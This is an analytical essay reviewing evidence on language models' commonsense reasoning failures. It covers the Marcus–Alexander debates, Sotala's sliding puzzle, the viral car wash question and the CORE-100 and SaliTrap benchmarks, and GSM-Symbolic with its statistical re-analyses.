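In June 2022 Scott Alexander made a more careful comparison in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave nine of the GPT-2 items, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly he judged. The model now correctly answered that there were three trophies, but it still answered that a bottle which had lost all its water had about a third of a litre left, and that keys left in a pub were "now in my purse".

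Alexander thought the answer about the keys was reasonable, since "now" suggests that they had moved. When he reworded the sentence, the model said that the keys would be gone by morning. When he asked a direct question, which was fairer but was also his third attempt, the model said that they were on the table in the bar.

Alexander then tried the six failures from the 2020 article on the newer model and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In its answer, the lawyer still chose the bathing suit, but the model added that this would not normally be proper court dress, and he gave it half a mark.

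Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by running the whole collection again, this time with 80 prompts at a single setting. Successes rose from 45% to 50% and failures fell from 45% to 40%. They agreed that the bizarre answers had mostly gone and that the remaining errors were subtler, but some items had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could not have seen this kind of decline.

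That criticism is correct, but the small overall rise is not good evidence that the model had barely improved. Even with a random sample of 80 prompts, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and these prompts were not chosen at random. The scoring was also strict. In one story, a diner spills soup while trying to drink it from a napkin, and the model sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon. The answer was marked as a failure because it added that a fork or a straw might do if there were no spoons.

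Davis acknowledged that his list of other tests from the same weeks, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), was "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", because it left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 had answered correctly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten has since reported that newer models handle the examples from Marcus's GPT-2 essay perfectly well.

### What remains after a mistake is fixed

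Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, and Marcus or another critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A larger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander did not think this proved Marcus wrong, since people could improve an old-fashioned chatbot complaint by complaint without ever making it intelligent. But he argued that none of the published failures showed what the models supposedly lacked, because each one went away within a year or two.

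Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. He argued that they still lacked a world model, an internal representation of things and how they behave that a system can use to work out what would happen, and that more text only gave them better patterns to imitate. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so it might have added the published examples. Marcus also described a new failure, in which Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve answers. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

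Alexander had also tried a similar item of his own for each GPT-2 item, and he found no sign that anyone had added Marcus's wording by hand. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had stored answers to the published examples, though it does not rule out extra training on questions of the same type.

Marcus's reply has a different weakness. He had offered the failures as evidence that a world model was missing. If their disappearance is not evidence that one has begun to form, he needs another way to tell whether it has. He did propose a test, which was how easily he and Davis could find new failures. He offered to bet that they would find plenty within a day if given unrestricted access to GPT-4.

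Alexander declined, because he expected the same. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, he explained that he and Marcus disagreed about what such failures mean. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%, and he asked whether the child had a world model. Alexander thought world-modelling was probably a deep form of pattern matching that develops gradually, in children as in networks, though his confidence in this theory was close to 50%. Marcus thought a larger transformer would not acquire world-modelling on its own.

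The comparison with the child shows that a single silly mistake does not rule out understanding, but it shows little else. It involved one child and a short list of questions, and similar totals do not show that she and GPT-3 got the same questions wrong. Alexander also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he did not talk about what he had not seen. His answer looks more like a refusal to accept the terms of the test than an inability to reason.

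Alexander ended with forecasts, including a 66% probability that before 2030 some deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old on questions of this kind.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander's earlier post took its name from a bet with a reader called Vitor about AI image generators. In 2022 these programs often drew the right objects but got the relations between them wrong. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real internal world model, while Alexander expected larger models to be enough.

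Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, including the fox, a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth, and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the five descriptions each had at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

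| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Raters at the company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge's founder, Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

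Alexander claimed victory too early in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, but Surge's raters accepted only the cat, and he withdrew the claim and waited.

Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but not that the models had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he pointed out that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Within an hour he had found half a dozen such failures, and he predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

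Training on the five descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander found that it failed on a harder description of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He suggested that the model was running out of something like working memory. On this evidence, GPT-4o could combine a few objects and properties in new ways but made mistakes when there were more.

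The two men also used different standards. Alexander's terms applied Gwern's rule, since one good picture in ten was enough. A model that got a description right one time in five would have an 89% chance of passing it under the bet, and a 41% chance of failing all four of Marcus's attempts. Alexander reported that GPT-4o's winning pictures were right at the first try, which was better than the terms required. However, the bet was about pictures, so it provides little evidence about how a model reasons in words.

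### Sotala's asymmetry

By 2025 critics expected later models to get their examples right. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala took a set of simple failures as strong evidence that language models would not reach general intelligence without some new breakthrough. He added that he would not change his mind at all if later models passed all the same tests.

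His main example was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. He asked several models, most of them reasoning models, for the shortest way from one arrangement to another. In the solution from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pieces vanished and reappeared. Other models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves after "careful consideration", but the correct number is 15.

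Claude evidently had access to a better method. When Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. He saw the same weakness in fiction he wrote with Claude. A character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and later in the scene she touched the object in her pocket. Sotala concluded that the models tended to apply a familiar pattern without taking the actual problem into account.

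There is a good case for the asymmetry. The puzzle mattered to Sotala only as a sample of the many easy tasks that nobody had specifically trained the models to do. Once he had published it, it was no longer a fair sample, because developers could train a model on sliding puzzles. The model would then pass whether or not it had become any better at unfamiliar problems. A success would therefore show very little, although a failure would still count against the model.

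Solving a published puzzle provides very little evidence that a model has the general ability, but it still provides some unless developers almost certainly trained the model on that puzzle. In an invented example, a model solves the puzzle 95% of the time if it has the ability or has trained on the puzzle, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the chance of such training is 50%, a model without the ability will solve the puzzle about 53% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 1.8. This multiplier approaches 1, which would mean no evidence, only as the chance of training approaches 100%.

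Replies to the post soon supplied a case where the chance was close to zero. One commenter gave the puzzle to OpenAI's o1, released before the post, and it found the answer. Another got the same result from o3. Both models wrote and ran a breadth-first search, a program that tries every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on, until it finds the shortest solution. Using a program was fair because Sotala's complaint was that models know the right method but don't apply it unless someone nudges them, and these two applied it unprompted. A third commenter found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search but gave an answer of 23 without running it.

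The puzzle may also have tested the ability to keep track of a board through text alone, in addition to flexible thinking. A commenter tried to solve it as a language model must, by writing only text, without drawing or copying and pasting. He repeatedly lost track of where the pieces were, forgot earlier moves and at one point confused the current position with the target. He eventually found a 15-move solution and saw that none could be shorter, because the pieces start a total of 15 squares away from their targets and each move shifts one piece by one square. This auxiliary demand is considerable, although a person is more likely than Claude was to notice that a piece has disappeared.

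Sotala was initially about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. While answering comments, he worked out how a model might learn to check its own writing for anything strange or inconsistent with earlier details, and he lowered that figure to at most 30%. The failures had not changed, but their weight as evidence depended on how hard he thought they would be to fix.

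Another commenter objected that many people had already named some failure as proof of a permanent limit and had been proved wrong within months. Sotala answered that he was not predicting that models would never solve sliding puzzles. He expected them to learn whatever developers trained them on and to keep failing at other simple tasks. A model that learns to solve a puzzle he listed therefore doesn't refute his prediction, which can be tested only with new tasks. He also expected models to produce few novel results. Models have since solved open mathematical problems, which a later section describes, and this is strong evidence against that second prediction.

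Tic-tac-toe is one of the few items in the post that someone later retested. Sotala quoted a player who repeatedly beat o1 with the same fork, a move that threatens two lines at once. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter reported that the ordinary version still lost in the typical way, while the version that reasons before it answers blocked the first fork and won.

Sotala also quoted someone who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier and kept them private. DeepSeek's model solved two and OpenAI's o3-mini solved three. Because the puzzles were private, developers cannot have trained on them, but outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. Their author had never tried them on people.

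## The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posting as Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026) notes in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. People soon tried other distances and chatbots and mostly got the same advice, according to MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*.

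The right answer depends on a hidden constraint, the unstated fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Four replies on social media are no better evidence than the published failures of GPT-3, but this mistake was easy to reproduce, and within months several researchers had built experiments around it.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger trial for Opper, which sells access to many language models through a single service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and write down its reasoning. When asked once, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right in all ten runs, 15 in some, and 33 in none.

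Opper also had the survey firm Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human figure, with seven right answers in ten, but the two numbers measure different things. GPT-5's answer varied between runs, while each person answered only once. The survey therefore can't show whether individuals' answers also vary or whether some people are reliably right and others reliably wrong.

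Opper has a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable. Wunderlich's article ends by recommending "context engineering", which means supplying a model with examples and background, and Opper sells tools for this. But Opper published the data from every run, and later researchers found the same weakness.

A more serious concern is that Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. The version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that reasons first was right in eight of ten runs, while the version that does not was never right. A ranking of models under default settings therefore partly reflects those settings. Ten runs are also too few to support Wunderlich's conclusion that the right answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it, because a model that is right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of being wrong in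 all ten.

Other critics blamed the question's wording, which doesn't say where the car is. Someone who sincerely asks whether to walk presumably has a reason to consider it, perhaps because the car is already there. That may account for some of the human answers, since people expect questions to make sense. It explains the models' answers less well, because their written reasons were nearly always that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even wrote that the car might need to be driven into an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

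Newer models do better, but not reliably. Opper's *I need to wash my car* is a later poll of four models, in which Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose driving and Grok 4.3 chose walking. GPT-5.5 chose walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, where the question began with "I want" instead of "I need". Each poll took one answer per model, so GPT-5.5's change could be due to the wording or to chance.

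### Why "drive" is an ambiguous answer

Some of the right answers in Wunderlich's trial were odd. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs, it gave much the same argument each time but recommended walking. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten runs, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only four. Flash Lite may have understood the errand, or it may have had a tendency to recommend driving.

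A model can answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is its usual answer to questions of this kind. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on this ambiguity. One way to separate the two explanations is to ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes account of the car will now say "walk", while one with a fixed preference will still say "drive". A paired test uses two nearly identical questions like these, with a constraint that applies in only one of them. Most earlier tests, including the brainteaser collection BrainBench, score only questions where the constraint applies.

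Before they built their pairs, Li and colleagues measured how distance affected the answers of seven openly available models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They read off the probabilities of the two answers directly and computed a score:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score above zero means the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning walking was about nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as probable.

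They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on distance. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, its car wash scores would form a flat line below zero. Instead, all seven models' car wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee scores did, but were lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres. It still favoured walking to the car wash at 1 kilometre and changed to driving by 2 kilometres.

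The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings, but its curve also sloped. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's trial, it was right in only one of ten runs.

A sloping curve is compatible with sound reasoning. Someone who knows that the car must come along could still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, since a long trip gives a second reason to drive. The stronger evidence of failure is that six models crossed the line between the two answers and recommended walking. The gap between the curves is hard to interpret, because the two questions differ in more than the constraint. The word "car" might make "drive" more probable whatever the errand. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps, so the results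 measure their immediate preference, not what they could work out.

### How far the weakness extends

Li and colleagues next wrote 500 everyday questions, called HOB, and asked 14 models each one ten times. In each question, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. Presence constraints require an object to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. The others concern whether the means can do the job, whether a precondition holds, whether a business offers the service, and whether a step or deadline has been missed.

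Where a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, so they don't generally ignore unstated facts. They were right only 61.5% of the time on presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other four kinds. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, they also did worse with a strong cue (70%) than with a weak one (84%).

HOB also contained rewritten questions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. That looks like a fixed preference for the cautious answer, but the rewrites changed much more than the constraint, and the two versions differed in length by ten words on average. Li and colleagues needed pairs with fewer other differences to establish whether such a preference explained the result.

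### CORE-100 and selectivity

CORE-100 consists of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". The sensible choice reverses because a person can carry a lamp home on foot but not a couch. Li and colleagues call the version with the constraint Active and the other Removed. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

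Claude drafted the scenarios, and people decided which ones to keep. Five raters judged each version of a scenario, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. At least four of the five had to agree on the better action, and two other people had to agree that the versions differed only in the intended fact. Of the 141 candidates, 41 were dropped, including the car wash question that led to the benchmark. It failed validation even after a rewrite.

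Li and colleagues also preregistered the analysis, fixing their main hypotheses and code before collecting the models' answers. This limits the freedom to pick whichever comparison turns out well. They logged five amendments. The most substantial lowered the required rating for natural wording from 4 to 3 out of 5, because the old threshold would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

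Ten models answered each version seven times. The scoring uses two rates. The first, pA, is how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. The second, pR, is how often it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0, even though it would get full marks under ordinary scoring. Paired accuracy, (1 + S)/2, converts S to a more familiar scale, on which the perfect model gets 1 and the model that always answers "drive" gets 0.5.

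OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its paired accuracy was (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805. It would have scored 92% on a test with only Active questions.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
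| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

A model under-activates when it misses a constraint that applies, as in the car wash mistake, and over-activates when it applies one that is absent. All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so every model's accuracy on Active questions alone was higher than its paired accuracy. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on Active questions because it never missed a constraint, but fourth on paired accuracy because it applied absent constraints in 18% of its Removed answers.

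Wrongly advising someone to walk is the worse error in practice, because a person who walks to have a car washed wastes the trip, while one who drives to buy a gift card still gets the card. Paired accuracy weights the two errors equally, so it is a better measure of whether a model takes account of the constraint than of how useful its advice is.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the raters, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. The raters' score is also too high, because an item was included only if at least four of the five raters gave the expected judgment on both versions. This guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about what GPT-5.4 achieved without that advantage. A fair comparison would need people who had no part in choosing the scenarios.

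The models again did worst on presence constraints, though Li and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison and it rests on only 16 scenarios. Across the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers on presence and in 100% on the other four kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence items. Over-activation was about equally common for all five kinds of constraint.

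Grading can distort these results further, because many researchers have a language model mark the answers and tell it what each item is meant to test. When Li and colleagues gave such a grader the constraint from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the Removed version as wrong. The same grader made no mistakes on the 480 answers they checked when it was given only the question and the correct answer.

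### Prompts that seem to fix the mistake

Jo varied the instructions that came before the car wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the distance set at 100 metres. With no instructions, it never chose driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding that the user's car was parked in the driveway, along with other personal details, raised the share of answers that chose driving to 30%.

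A method from job interview training worked much better. It has the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, before making a recommendation. With this method and the adviser role, Claude was right in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. With every layer of instructions combined, it was right in all 20 trials.

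The interview method contains no facts about cars, so Claude must already have had the knowledge it needed to answer the question. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the 33 models that never answered it correctly in Wunderlich's test.

The improvement did not hold up in a longer prompt. In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short interview prompt, the model was right 100 times out of 100. When the same method was part of the much longer instructions for Jo's interview coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo suspected instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to answer first and reason afterwards. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, said that the car had to be there, and ended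 by recommending driving. Jo withdrew the first paper's suggestion that its results supported the design of the product.

Both studies used one question and one family of models, and neither included a version in which walking was the right answer. A prompt that just made Claude favour driving would have scored equally well. Li and colleagues tested for this by adding three general prompts to CORE-100, such as one asking for a list of the conditions that the goal requires. They tried each on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably raised selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints far more often and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Its score on Active questions barely changed, so ordinary scoring would not have shown the decline.

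Prompts may have helped so much in Jo's first study and so little here because CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply. A model that does no reasoning beforehand must therefore choose before it lists any conditions, the order Jo found harmful. The one reliable gain fits this explanation, since it was in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. GPT-5.4's results fit too. Asking it for a list of conditions raised its score on HOB, where it could answer freely, but recovered almost none of its missed presence constraints on CORE-100. The two tests also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement to any one difference. Running CORE-100 with the answer on the last line would be a simple check.

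### Tasks that cannot be done

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to requests that are impossible as stated. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such requests, each with prices, times and other numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. For example, a user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't produce the plan anyway. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items, and eight passed fewer than 30%.

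Those percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept items that had defeated at least one of four strong models, and when a model noticed the trap in an item, they had the item rewritten to hide it better. Those four models were also among the 12 they later tested. They acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a way to expose weaknesses. Unlike CORE-100, their study did not test people, and it included no feasible counterparts to the impossible tasks, so a model that objected to every request would get full marks.

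Wu and colleagues also took replies from four models in which the model noticed the impossibility but went ahead anyway. They asked again, this time either stating the problem outright or asking about the bare fact without the surrounding task, and more than 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but that the way a task is framed suppresses it. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but in those the model had already noticed the problem. They did not retest the replies in which a model never raised it, which made up 29% to 60% of answers, depending on the model.

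DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap and came third from last. Evidently, a model can choose correctly between two short options yet fail to interrupt a long calculation to report that the plan can't work, so neither score measures common sense in general.

The viral post exposed a real weakness. Several capable models still overlook the need to bring an object along, even though they handle most other hidden constraints well. The post could not have revealed the opposite error, which was more common in all ten models on CORE-100, because people have little reason to post about a chatbot that recommends driving to buy a gift card.

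## Altered maths problems and lengthened puzzles

The car wash studies changed one fact in a question to see whether the answer changed with it. School mathematics suits this method because a program can put new names and numbers into a problem and compute the new answer, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. With puzzles, researchers can add pieces without changing the rules. A group at Apple used these methods in two widely discussed papers, one for each method, and concluded both times that language models have serious limits as reasoners. Critics have since examined both experiments in detail.

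### One hundred questions, fifty versions each

GSM8K is a popular test of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube must hold 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 such questions with variables, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave 5,000 new questions, which they grouped into 50 tests of 100.

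GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, on school maths problems with altered names and numbers. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and an instruction to work step by step. The same model's score varied from one set of altered problems to the next, and the best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 percentage points apart. Most models also did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Changing only the names left the average close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

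The group then made the questions harder by adding conditions. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One added condition cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. A second condition then also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers it to $18.

The last test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

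The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added condition | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

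Adding irrelevant clauses lowered the two stronger models' scores far more than any other change did, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than repeating solutions or steps seen before. They hypothesise that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated steps from their training data. But even Phi-3-mini got 81% of their newly generated questions right, and it cannot have memorised those answers. It may have memorised a procedure for each type of question, but a pupil doing long division also applies a memorised procedure to new numbers.

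### How much of the drop was chance

A score on 100 questions is an estimate, just as a poll of 100 voters is. Suppose that a model gets 90% of questions of a certain kind right in the long run. The typical error in its score on 100 of them, called the standard error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of the true figure, so between 84% and 96%. A fall from 90% to 86% on a new test could easily be chance.

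Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. A difference is significant here if a model equally good at both sets of questions would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

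They also argued that the variation between the 50 tests was unsurprising. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on each test is 4 points, and the best and worst scores on 50 independent tests would typically differ by about 18 points. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by less than that.

The gap was probably smaller because the tests were not independent. Each one contained the same 100 questions with different names and numbers. A model that misunderstands how the phone charges work will get most of the 50 versions of that question wrong, and a model that understands them will get most of the versions right. After the first few versions, the rest add little information. In the same way, weighing 100 people 50 times each gives a much poorer estimate of a country's average weight than weighing 5,000 people once. A standard formula converts the 5,000 answers into an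 equivalent number of independent ones:

5,000 / (1 + 49r)

Here r is the correlation between a model's answers to different versions of the same question. The 5,000 answers are equivalent to 5,000 independent answers if r is 0, 196 if r is 0.5, and only 100 if r is 1, meaning the model gets either all 50 versions of a question right or all 50 wrong. Treating all 5,000 as independent will greatly overstate how precisely we know a model's performance on school problems in general.

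*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that lets each template have its own level of difficulty. The drop was significant for eight of them. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if no model's performance had really dropped. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60% on the originals to 40% on the new questions.

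Their retest also casts doubt on some of the figures that Ivanova's group relied on. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7b both score 25.6% on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8B also share a score. When Długosz and colleagues ran the base versions themselves, Gemma-7b's large drop disappeared and Llama3-8B's large improvement became a drop. The original drop and improvement were two of the four significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis, and they may come from a mistake in the published table.

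A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. In the retest, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions. These results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions and several of the models are closely related. But Ivanova's group also found weak evidence of a decline when they considered several model families together, so a small average decline is likely, and contamination is one possible cause.

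### Larger numbers and different prompts

Larger numbers are another possible cause. In the toy question, the original total was 62, but the template used only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova's group estimated that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that question right 87% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82% of the time with the template's numbers. If other templates had a similar effect, this would account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For one version of Llama3-8B, however, the estimates differed by less than one point.

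Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed this explanation because the range of numbers had not grown much and the models were good at arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were systematically larger. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. But arithmetic cannot explain the whole drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that a version of Gemma2-9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a problem with four equations, a difference of that size would lower the score by about 2 points, but this model's score fell by 8.

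Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the eight solved examples in the prompt in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as short Python programs, which a computer ran so that the model did not have to do the arithmetic. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts. Phi-2 still did much worse on the new questions with both ordinary-language prompts, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler kind of program, it got 63% of the original questions and 67% of the new ones right. Apparently it had understood the problems but miscalculated when it worked in ordinary language.

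A gap can also disappear because a model fails so many of the original questions that it has little room to do worse on the altered ones. Llama3-8B's score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with one of the ordinary-language prompts and to 16% with the other, often because it gave no answer. For two other models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation of the original drop than reliance on learned patterns. They concluded that different models fail for different reasons, which is a weaker claim than that none of them relies on memory. All of the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters. GPT-4o's score barely dropped, from 95.0% on the original questions to 94.9% on the new ones.

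In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who has truly understood a school problem will solve it every time, so a model that solves it with one set of names and fails with another has not understood it. Name changes are their best evidence because they leave the arithmetic the same. But the argument works only if anyone who can reason through such a problem never slips. They acknowledged that people slip too, but judged the rate to be extremely small without testing any people. A model that solves nine out of ten versions is less reliable than a careful adult, but it may still have solved those nine by reasoning.

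### Clauses that should make no difference

The statistical objections do not weaken the result of the test with irrelevant clauses. Długosz and colleagues left that test out of their re-analysis, and Ivanova's group found that the drop in scores was statistically significant for every model. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, about ten times the standard error in the example above.

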